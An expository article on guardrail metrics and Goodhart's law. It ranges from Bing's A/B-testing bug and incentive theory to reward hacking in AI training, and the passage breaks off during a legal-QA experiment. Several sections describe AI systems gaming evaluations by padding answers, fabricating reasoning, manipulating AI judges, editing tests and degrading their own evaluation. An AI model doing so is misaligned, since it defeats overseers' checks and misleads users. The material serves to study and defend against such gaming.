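# Guardrail metrics: using secondary measures to catch gaming of a main objective

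## What guardrail metrics are and why proxies get exploited

A guardrail metric is a secondary measure that people watch, or enforce, while they try to improve a main measure. It must not get worse by more than a stated amount. The aim is to stop people from improving the main measure in ways that damage whatever it stands for. Companies use guardrail metrics when they test changes to their websites, and hospitals use them under another name. They can also be used in training AI systems, where a model learns by raising a score.

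A bug at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, shows the problem that guardrail metrics address. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test, in which a site randomly assigns users to the existing version or a changed one and compares the averages. The bug gave one group of users very poor search results, but distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had made query share (Bing's portion of all web searches) and revenue per search two of their top long-term goals, so by those measures the broken version looked like a big success.

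Both numbers rose because the search results were bad. People who did not find what they wanted typed another query, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money for a while, until customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure they split the monthly number of distinct queries into a product:

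queries per month = (users per month) × (sessions per user) × (distinct queries per session)

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The first term, the number of users, is no use in an experiment because the design fixes how many users land in each group. The third, queries per session, is ambiguous because more queries may mean that people are struggling with a task, and fewer may mean that they have given up. The remaining term, sessions per user, should rise when people are satisfied and come back. Kohavi and colleagues made it a key component of Bing's "overall evaluation criterion", the quantity that decides whether a change goes live. Their account of the bug gives no figure for sessions per user, so the case for using it rests on this reasoning rather than on evidence that it fell. The metric is also imperfect, since someone who gives up and tries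 again an hour later starts a second session.

### The terms

Bing's *true goal* was something like people finding what they need and staying with the search engine for years. Nobody can measure that in a two-week test. A *headline metric* is the proxy that people optimise or reward instead; either queries per user or revenue per user could have been Bing's. A *guardrail metric* is a secondary measure that must not fall by more than a set *tolerance* (statisticians call this a non-inferiority margin) while the headline metric improves. Kohavi and colleagues come close to stating one when they say they want revenue to rise without hurting engagement measures such as sessions per user. The same quantity can therefore be part of the headline metric in one test and a guardrail in another.

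An *exploit* is any way of raising a metric without serving the true goal, whether or not it is intentional. The Bing bug, for example, was an unplanned exploit. *Gaming* means the same thing below.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system that is trained or asked to maximise a score finds a way to exploit that score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Let r\*(x, y) be the true value of output y in response to input x, and r̃(x, y) the score used in training. The difference r\* − r̃ is the "proxy gap", and reward hacking occurs when optimisation systematically shifts a model towards outputs that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. They attribute the gap to compressing the many dimensions of human aims into a single score, which gives very different outputs the same score. For example, a flawed checker can give full marks to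 both a valid proof and a fabricated one, and if the fabrication is easier to produce, training will tend to find it.

The damage done by a gap between a proxy and the goal depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard someone pushes the metric and how powerful a search they use. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the simplest case as a cut-off, where a decision-maker accepts only states of the world in which the metric is at least c. Raising c raises the pressure. Training a large model for weeks against a fixed score applies far more pressure than choosing the best of five page designs, so a proxy that works well for choosing a design may be useless for training the model.

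In the AI industry, "guardrails" usually means the filters around a chatbot that block or rewrite harmful requests and answers. Those filters act on one exchange at a time, whereas a guardrail metric summarises many cases and informs a decision about a whole change or a whole model. The two can be used together, as when a developer tightens a filter and uses the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks as a guardrail metric.

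### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The two laws people cite on this subject both date from the 1970s, and the original versions are narrower than the slogan that replaced them. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to a paper on British monetary management that the economist Charles Goodhart wrote for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Manheim and Garrabrant quote the law as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

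Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy, and an unsigned first-person account that circulates online, *Goodhart's law* (2018), gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Of the several ways to measure that quantity, each country tended to pick the one with the most stable past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but the writer noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The account calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, which is a reason not to treat it as a theorem.

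Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, argued that the more decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. The number becomes less accurate, and the activity it measures gets worse. The second effect is more serious for anyone who sets targets, because discarding a bad number doesn't undo a year of bad teaching.

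*Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary on open research, credits the best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law states that a measure becomes unreliable when it is optimized as a target, but it doesn't specify how. Whether a second metric would help depends on the mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, which often occur together.

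*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose the metric M equals the true goal G plus random error. Picking the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. If G and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, and the error averages zero, candidates who score ten points above average on M will on average be only five points above average on G. In the standard example, height goes with basketball skill, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest, as Manheim observes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018). Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nonetheless treats it as the easiest kind to beat, since a Bayesian can discount high scores in advance.

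A guardrail is of little use in this case, because the true goal still improves, though by less than the metric suggests. A second measure with independent errors would show the smaller gain but no decline. Whether the goal keeps improving depends on how the error is distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed error produces only a weak effect, whereas error with a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal makes M and G negatively correlated among the top scores. Under strong enough selection, the highest scorers then tend to be worse than those just below them, and an independent second measure could reveal the harm.

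*Extremal* failure happens when pressure moves the system into conditions where the old relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range. Predictions of storm damage based on the gauge will be good on ordinary days and bad in a hurricane. A second metric can reveal this only if it still works in those conditions. A record of damaged roofs would work, but another gauge of the same make would fail in the same way as the first.

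In *causal* failure, someone changes the proxy but this doesn't improve the goal. Manheim notes that pupils who sit at the front tend to get better marks, but a teacher who moves the weakest pupils forward will probably just destroy the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a similar case in AI training, in which a reward model (a model trained to predict human judgements) has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training a chatbot to raise its score from this model makes its answers longer but no better.

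A second metric is most useful here, provided that it depends on the goal by some route other than the headline metric. The Bing bug is an example. Queries rose because users were frustrated, not because they were loyal, and a count of return visits should distinguish the two. But if a change merely wastes effort, as with the seating plan, the second metric stays flat, and a rule that only flags declines will let the change pass. To notice the waste, someone has to ask why a supposed improvement in learning didn't change the test results.

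*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own aims. In the usual story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call supposed history, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A count of live snakes would have exposed the scheme while the breeders had no reason to care about the count. If the bounty had depended on that count too, they would have hidden the snakes. A second metric can therefore reveal this kind of failure, but it may stop doing so once rewards depend on it.

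*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that "regressional" does not feel like anything the original law was about. Both objections have force. As Manheim and Garrabrant say, an adversary works through the other three mechanisms, so "adversarial" describes who is exploiting the metric more than how the metric fails. But knowing who is exploiting it is more important for designing guardrails.

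### Where the idea came from

Worry about single measures is older than either law. V. F. Ridgway collected examples in 1956, which the accounting professor James Martin summarises in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*. Managers judged an employment office's interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so the interviewers rushed and placed few applicants. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month took the quick ones at the end of the month and left urgent, difficult ones waiting. Production managers trying to set monthly records neglected repairs.

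Ridgway doubted the remedy of measuring more things, which Peter Drucker had recommended two years earlier. When there are several measures with no stated weights, employees have to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another, and they can relieve pressure on one by putting less effort into another. Combining the measures into one weighted score reduces that temptation, but in Ridgway's US Air Force example it also led to tension between crews, lower morale and distorted communication. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, even a measure that managers collect only for information has effects, because staff are likely to think it defines what matters in the job.

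In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove, then president of the chip maker Intel, advised managers to pair an indicator with another that measures the opposite effect. A manager who tracks stock levels, for example, would also track how often stock runs out. Health-care improvement teams call the second indicator a balancing measure. A hospital that tries to shorten patients' stays also tracks readmissions, because it could shorten stays by sending people home too early.

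Guardrail metrics became routine through online experiments. Teams use an overall evaluation criterion to measure whether a change achieves its goal, and guardrails to check that it doesn't cause unacceptable harm. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends computing a core set of metrics for every experiment, whichever feature the team has changed. The set includes guardrails and measures of user satisfaction, engagement and data quality. A team that picked its own guardrails each time would tend to choose ones for problems it already expected.

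### Accidents and optimisers that react

Grove's manager and Microsoft's engineers mostly want protection from accidents, which is the easier job. The Bing bug had nothing to do with anyone's choice of metrics, and its damage would have shown up in the same places if Bing had watched a different measure. A designer guarding against accidents can therefore check which measures fell after past mistakes and reasonably expect them to fall next time. The guardrail needs to be little more than sensitive and relevant.

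A guardrail becomes less reliable when its reading affects what the optimiser tries next, as when an employee's bonus depends on it or a training algorithm subtracts a penalty for each breach. The algorithm can get around the guardrail without understanding it, because training drops behaviour that is penalised and keeps behaviour that raises the main metric without a penalty. The harm that remains is, almost by definition, harm the guardrail does not measure. The guardrail's past reliability is also weaker evidence, because the designer observed its link to harm before anyone was optimising against it. Goodhart's law is about regularities of this kind, which tend to break down once they are used for control.

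Honest product teams can drift from the first situation into the second. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved their target metric, so teams try many ideas. Over the years, a company that ships whatever passes, and reworks whatever fails until it passes, selects for changes whose harms its guardrails don't detect, even if no engineer games anything.

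Adding more guardrails helps somewhat. Manheim argues that several metrics in tension are harder to game, since each tends to require different behaviour. That seems right for people with limited time and patience. But Manheim and Garrabrant say that using several metrics "follows similar dynamics" to using one, and a strong enough search can look for outputs that satisfy all the metrics and still miss the goal.

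AI systems have become better at exploiting the measures they are optimised against within a few years. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial failure out of its results in 2022 because the models it studied were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its findings might break down once models were. Four years later, Wang and colleagues describe models that learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. They arrange the exploits on a rising scale, from padding answers, through fabricating reasoning and manipulating an AI judge, to rewriting the tests themselves. The scale is part of a hypothesis about how these behaviours develop, and a given model need not develop them in that order. Test rewriting is still a problem for guardrails built from test results, because a model that can edit the tests can make both the main metric and the guardrail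 pass.

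## Working out which exploits to guard against

A designer choosing guardrails can predict which exploits people or a training algorithm might find, or wait for exploits to appear and patch them one at a time. In AI training, each patch tends to bring new gaming in some quality nobody was monitoring, according to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026). It makes more sense to start from the true goal and ask what the metric leaves out.

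### Listing what the headline leaves out

A team can look for exploits by first listing the qualities that make up the true goal. For each quality, the team checks whether the headline metric would fall if that quality got worse and everything else stayed the same. If the metric would not fall, the team considers how someone could raise the metric by sacrificing that quality. Every plausible way to do so is an exploit, and the sacrificed quality is a candidate for a guardrail.

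*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a system that ranks posts or videos, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Suppose revenue is the main objective. A ranking can raise it by promoting clickbait, which lowers engagement quality, by repeating whatever each user clicked last, which reduces diversity, or by encouraging compulsive use, which harms well-being. Engagement quality, diversity and well-being are therefore candidate guardrails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell regard revenue as straightforward to measure, engagement quality and diversity as costly, and community well-being as extremely hard, so a busy team will probably leave well-being unguarded.

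Some headline metrics improve when an aspect of quality declines. At Bing, for example, queries per user rose when the search results got worse. These metrics deserve attention first, because lowering quality both improves the score and saves the optimiser effort.

The list of qualities won't reveal every exploit, because some involve no trade-off between qualities. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. A designer therefore also needs to ask how the number could rise with no change in the work behind it. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, uses a rubric that covers both kinds of exploit. It defines reward hacking as any behaviour that raises the measured reward without solving the problem, obtains the hidden tests or reference solution through a channel meant to stay closed, or subverts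 the measuring apparatus. To anticipate the last two, the designer must list everything the agent can read or edit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives a parser, a metadata file and a benchmark script as examples of things an agent may find during ordinary work and then exploit.

Neither list will ever be complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying a reward to drafting a contract, which leaves things out because writing everything down is impossible or too expensive. It concludes that AI researchers should design systems assuming that some gap between the reward and human aims will remain.

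### Why effort leaves unmeasured work

The theory behind the procedure comes from the economics of pay. In older models, a worker had one task, so incentive pay served only to motivate effort and share risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, where pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Its example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills on the test.

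In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The school observes only t₁ plus some noise, and pays α₁ for each unit of that measure. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's own marginal cost rises, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The teacher's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the noise in the test.

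If the test is perfectly accurate (σ² = 0) and B₁ and B₂ both equal 1, the best bonus rate is 0.5 in a school where the two kinds of teaching draw on the same energy (C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5). It is 1.5, three times as high, in a school where each kind makes the other easier (C₁₂/C₂₂ = −0.5). The rates differ because rewarding the teaching that the test measures also affects the teaching that it doesn't.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, similarly argued that when a measure differs from the employer's objective, pay based on it will not in general give the best possible incentives, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) build on this in *Misaligned Agents*, where a manager has private information about which decisions will raise measured performance. Strong incentives push resources towards those decisions even if actual output hardly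 changes. A quality can therefore have its own metric and still be open to gaming. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Collecting more data makes a metric less noisy but doesn't reduce its distortion.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the extreme case, in which an optimiser maximises only the proxy. The true goal depends on a set of attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above that minimum, the optimiser could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and moving the freed resources to an attribute the proxy includes.

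Reaching the floor need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must have a low enough floor. Optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually takes true utility below any given level, regardless of the algorithm.

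In the ranking example, true utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even spread gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, optimizing it brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. True utility rises for a while before it falls, so a team that checks only the early results will think the proxy is working.

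### The distortion index

Wang and Huang apply the multi-task model to AI training and try to predict where distortion will appear. They start from axioms they think no alignment researcher would deny. The first four are that quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. The fifth, about how tools interact, matters only for agents that use tools.

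The true value of the agent's work is the sum of wᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ is the amount of quality i and wᵢ is its true weight. Effort eᵢ produces quality i with diminishing returns, qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), and total effort cannot exceed a budget B. The agent behaves as though the weights were

w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality

w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

where rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation gives to quality i. The "alignment gap" λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation rather than the true goal drives behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser would have a λ of 1.

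The agent shifts effort between qualities until the last unit of effort earns the same in each, which gives the first-order condition w̃ᵢ·gᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ for every quality that gets any effort. The ideal allocation satisfies the same condition with wᵢ in place of w̃ᵢ. Wang and Huang call the ratio Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ the distortion index. It equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and is always higher for measured ones. They prove that unmeasured qualities never get more than their ideal effort and usually get less, and that total true value falls short of the best possible.

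The first-order condition implies that the next unit of effort on quality i adds wᵢ·gᵢ′(eᵢ) = μ/Dᵢ in true value, where Dᵢ is the quality's index. Moving a little effort from a quality with a high index to one with a low index therefore always increases true value.

Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on its index relative to the others. Wang and Huang treat an index of 1 as the dividing line between too little effort and too much, but that doesn't hold in general. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, only the first is measured, λ is 0.8, and output equals the square root of effort. If the reward weight on the first quality is 0.9, its index is 0.92, but it gets 91% of the effort when its ideal share is a third.

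To use the index, a designer needs values for the weights. Wang and Huang propose estimating rᵢ from the reward model's gradients, or from small test changes if the model is a black box, and wᵢ from experts or user studies. They apply the idea to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter. If human raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward model learns to give user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the index predicts that training will produce a sycophantic chatbot.

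### When the same guardrail helps or hurts

A small example in this model shows how a guardrail can make things worse. There are three qualities, output is the square root of effort, the effort budget is 1, λ is 0.8, and every measured quality has a reward weight of 1. The first-order condition is then w̃ᵢ/(2√eᵢ) = μ, so the effort spent on each quality is proportional to the square of its effective weight.

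Suppose all three true weights are 1 and the headline metric measures only the first quality. The effective weights are then 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and their squares are 1, 0.04 and 0.04. Dividing each square by their total, 1.08, gives effort shares of 92.6%, 3.7% and 3.7%. The square roots of those shares add up to a true value of 1.35. An even split would give the best possible value, 1.73.

If the designer then adds a guardrail on the second quality by rewarding a second measure, the effective weights become 1, 1 and 0.2. True value rises to 1.54, even though displacement reduces effort on the third quality from 3.7% to 2.0%.

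If the third quality has a true weight of 4 instead, the same guardrail does harm.

| True weights | Measured qualities | Effort on first, second, third | True value | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | first | 92.6%, 3.7%, 3.7% | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1 | first and second | 49.0%, 49.0%, 2.0% | 1.54 | 1.73 |
| 1, 1, 4 | first | 59.5%, 2.4%, 38.1% | 3.39 | 4.24 |
| 1, 1, 4 | first and second | 37.9%, 37.9%, 24.2% | 3.20 | 4.24 |
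| 1, 1, 4 | first and third | 27.8%, 1.1%, 71.1% | 4.01 | 4.24 |

Whether the guardrail helps or harms depends on which qualities lose effort to the second one. With equal weights, the second quality gains about 45 percentage points of effort, nearly all from the first quality, which had far too much. With weights of 1, 1 and 4, it gains about 35 points, but 14 of them come from the third quality, which already had too little. The second quality ends up with 38% of the effort, though its ideal share is under 6%. If the other numbers stay fixed, the guardrail becomes harmful once the third quality's true weight passes about 2.6.

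A weaker guardrail would have worked. With a reward weight of about 0.24 on the second quality, true value rises slightly, to 3.43, and it falls below the unguarded level only when the weight exceeds about 0.5. A floor also works. True value is 3.42 if the agent must put at least the ideal 5.6% of its effort into the second quality but earns nothing for exceeding that. This supports treating a guardrail as a limit, as its definition suggests, rather than as another score to maximise.

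But guarding the third quality does much better than either, with a true value of 4.01. The distortion index can't show that it is the better choice, because both unmeasured qualities start at 0.2 and the first small shift of effort towards either is worth the same. The two differ in how much effort can go into them before returns drop, which depends on the true weights.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about which attributes to include in a proxy applies only to small changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the limited resource it uses. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the optimiser doesn't waste resources, small gains on the proxy are real gains. Other attributes may become the most sensitive once the world has changed enough, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating the proxy at regular intervals. A list of guardrails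 needs the same regular review, because a quality that was plentiful when the headline metric was low may be scarce by the time the metric is high.

### When displacement need not follow

In the example, the guardrail reduces effort on the third quality because the budget is fixed and fully used. Wang and Huang are right that computing power is finite at any given moment, but some of it may be unused. If each kind of effort had its own cost, with no shared limit, rewarding the second quality would not change effort on the third, and the guardrail would help in both versions of the example. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of independent tasks, where C₁₂ is zero. A coding agent with time to spare can run one more check without skipping another, but a nurse at the end of a full shift probably can't add a check without dropping something else.

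The example also assumes that improving one quality doesn't improve the others. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) likens the dimensions of an AI system's output to tasks that can be substitutes, where effort on one makes the other harder, or complements, where it makes the other easier. Wang and Huang accept that an unmeasured quality may "free-ride" on effort put into a related, measured one, though they expect some neglect to persist as long as the correlation is imperfect. Even a modest spillover can change whether a guardrail helps. Suppose that in the 1, 1, 4 case each unit of the second quality produced by direct effort also adds a quarter of a unit of the third. The guardrail then raises true value from 3.73 to 3.76. So when two candidate guardrails look equally important, the better choice is the one whose improvement tends to improve other qualities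 too.

The weakest assumption is that the designer knows the weights. Two experts who agree on everything except whether the third quality is worth twice or three times as much as the others would disagree about whether to add the guardrail. The alignment gap is also hard to estimate. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which requires a setting where the agent behaves as if nobody is scoring it. The model is better for finding out which disagreements matter than for calculating a guardrail's benefit precisely, and only field data can show whether effort moves this way in schools and hospitals.

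### Weakening the headline instead

Holmstrom and Milgrom did not themselves propose adding measures as a remedy. In their example, a home remodelling contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and things like courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which the owner can't. The burden on the contractor depends only on the total attention given, and up to a point the contractor will work without any bonus. The job is worthless to the owner if the unmeasured side gets no attention.

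Under these assumptions, a contractor offered any bonus for punctuality will focus entirely on punctuality. A contractor on a fixed fee has no reason to favour either part of the work and is willing to divide it as the owner prefers. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is the best linear contract, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. More generally, the harder an activity is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on activities that compete with it for attention.

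They point to some evidence that fits. Fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains usually get no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Owners have a reason to protect the long-term value of the business because they profit from it, but a manager on commission might let it decline. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, in districts where individual sales were hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two explanations for that second finding, so it is only loose support for either. Prendergast (1999), in a survey of research on incentives, likewise predicts that complex jobs in general will typically not have explicit performance contracts.

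Lowering the headline metric's reward weight from 1 to 0.5, with no guardrail, also does well in the three-quality example. When the true weights are equal, it raises true value from 1.35 to 1.51, just short of the 1.54 reached with the guardrail. When the true weights are 1, 1 and 4, it raises true value from 3.39 to 3.92, while the guardrail lowers it to 3.20.

Removing the reward entirely would give the ideal result in both cases, but the example is limited because total effort in Wang and Huang's model is fixed, so rewards can redirect it but never increase it. Similarly, the fixed fee works because the contractor will do a fair amount of work anyway. Removing the reward would not work for a worker who does nothing without a bonus, or for a model that has no other signal to learn from. The case for weaker incentives is strongest when much of the desired behaviour would occur without them.

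Chaigneau and Sahuguet argue that not all incentives need to be weak. In their model, the firm keeps strong incentives on the well-measured quality and appoints a manager who cares more than the firm does about the poorly measured one. They also warn that stronger incentives on the poorly measured quality would increase gaming. The same applies to guardrails, since rewarding a ranking system for a bad measure of well-being will mostly raise its score on that measure.

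Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, with strong incentives for the worker whose tasks are easy to measure and weak ones for the worker whose tasks are not. They also suggest that an employer can ban an activity outright, since a rule against personal phone calls is easier to enforce than one limiting them to 2% of working hours. If an exploit depends on one action, preventing that action may be simpler than measuring the damage.

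### Agents with many tools

Working out which exploits to guard against is harder for an AI agent that can use tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Wang and Huang's fifth axiom is that each tool adds at least one quality to check (whether the agent uses it correctly), and that a constant fraction α of tool pairs each add another (whether the output of one is fit to be the input of the other). An agent with T tools therefore has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to check. If α is 0.2 and evaluators check one quality per tool, they cover 5 of at least 7 qualities for an agent with five tools, or at most 71%. For an agent with fifty tools, they cover 50 of at least 295, or at most 17%. As the number of tools grows, coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of that number.

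The arithmetic is sound given the axiom, but it doesn't follow that reward hacking gets steadily worse. That conclusion assumes that losses rise whenever coverage falls. In the 1, 1, 4 example, adding the guardrail raises coverage from one quality to two, but the shortfall from the best possible value grows from 0.85 to 1.04. Counting qualities also treats a trivial interaction between two tools as equal to a dangerous one.

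Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single score for the whole task could cover every interaction. They reply that one number gives only one dimension of feedback, so it leaves almost everything uncontrolled. But true value in their own model is a single number, and an agent rewarded with that number would do the right thing. A single score can therefore work if it weights the qualities properly. They also predict that the same AI model will neglect unevaluated qualities more as it gains tools. This is testable, but they leave the experiments to future work.

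Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will go from exploiting gaps in the evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, by producing work that is harder to assess. They reason that extra effort on real quality brings diminishing returns, so past some level of capability the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. Beyond that point, a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off. They say they have not proved this. Their argument depends on the net benefit of manipulation rising steadily with capability, which they have not shown in general.

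A weaker version of the conjecture is that evaluation may lose accuracy as agents improve, even if none of them is trying to confuse it, because longer and more intricate work is harder to check. The exploits that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* studies don't settle the matter, because they target the mechanics of scoring, such as parsers and scripts, rather than produce output that is hard to judge. The two problems also need different defences. The grading system in *FrogNano* discards an agent's edits to the files that contain the hidden tests, so the agent gains nothing by weakening those tests, but this doesn't help when a program is too complicated for the tests to judge.

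## Choosing metrics that do not fail together with the headline

Once a team has listed the exploits it wants to catch, it needs a measure for each one. A good candidate passes five tests:

- *Sensitivity.* The measure moves when the harm occurs, by enough to stand out from ordinary variation.
- *Direction.* It gets worse when the harm occurs. Queries per user at Bing moved a lot when the search results broke, but they went up.
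- *Timeliness.* It moves before the team has to decide.
- *Cost of faking.* Getting a good reading without the quality takes more effort than providing the quality.
- *Independence.* An output that fools the headline metric doesn't usually fool this measure too.

A team can check sensitivity, direction and timeliness against its own past decisions. Difficulty of faking and independence are harder to check, because they depend on what an optimiser would do to a measure that nobody has yet tried to influence.

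### Testing candidates on past experiments

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes how Bing tested candidate metrics on past experiments whose effects on users were already known. When an analyst defined a new metric, the system computed it for each of more than 100 such experiments.

Labelling the experiments took the most work. Bing picked ones it expected to be informative, such as typical experiments from different parts of the product, ones with bugs known to have hurt users, and ones where the existing metrics were misleading. Each experiment's owner and a panel of analysts then looked at user studies, feedback and any other data they could find, and labelled the change as good or bad for users. Labels based only on the existing metrics would have favoured those metrics over any replacement. Launch decisions were also a poor guide, because Bing ran some experiments only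 to learn about behaviour and launched some infrastructure changes that had no effect on users. The hand-picked set was still biased towards interesting cases, so Bing encouraged analysts to recheck a promising metric on a random sample of recent experiments.

Bing scored sensitivity as the average size of the metric's test statistic across the collection, or more simply as the share of experiments in which the metric moved significantly. To score direction it used

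label agreement = max(N⁺, N⁻) / N

where N is the number of labelled experiments. N⁺ counts those in which the metric moved significantly and in line with the label, up for a positive label and down for a negative one. N⁻ counts those in which it moved significantly the other way. Taking the larger of the two allows for metrics like page load time, where lower is better.

Sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues had made a key component of Bing's evaluation criterion, agreed least with the labels among the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared. Their explanation is that people's need for web search is roughly constant, so extra sessions mostly have to come from a rival search engine, and few people switch within a short experiment. The metric has the right direction but lacks sensitivity and timeliness. Queries per user and clicks on advertisements agreed with the labels better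 when Bing treated a fall as an improvement, which is consistent with the effects of the bug. Measures of the search engine's own operation moved often but agreed fairly weakly with the labels.

Small changes to a metric's definition can matter a great deal. Bing had measured user effort by the time until the first click. When it counted only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds, the metric's sensitivity almost doubled and its agreement with the labels tripled, with no increase in disagreement.

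Label agreement, however, gives a guardrail as much credit for catching harms that the headline metric also caught as for catching harms it missed, so it isn't quite the right score. Suppose 40 past experiments were harmful and the headline metric fell in 30 of them. A candidate that fell in only those 30 would score very well but add nothing. A candidate that fell in only 12 of the 40 would be much more useful if 8 of those 12 were among the 10 that the headline metric missed. Bing's reports listed the experiments on which each pair of metrics disagreed, which is the information a team needs to count the harms that only the candidate caught.

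Bing's collection shows how a metric responds to ordinary product changes, but says little about how it would hold up against a training algorithm.

### A diagnostic that failed with the reward

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, show what can happen when training applies that kind of pressure. They trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question from the LegalBench benchmark. The model produced eight responses to each question, and training shifted it towards those that scored above the group's average.

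Sahoo and Shenk deliberately left correctness out of the score. The score was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal jargon terms (0.7) and the length in words (0.3). They measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped it at three. They logged correctness during training, but this did not affect the model. They then tested the model on 320 questions it had not trained on.

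| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a readable answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among those responses | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Confidence Theater Score | 0.836 | 0.982 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and to zero on nine of them. Nearly all of the drop came from responses that never gave an answer. One explained a contract clause at length, in a confident tone, without saying yes or no. Before training, the model had answered the same question correctly in two words.

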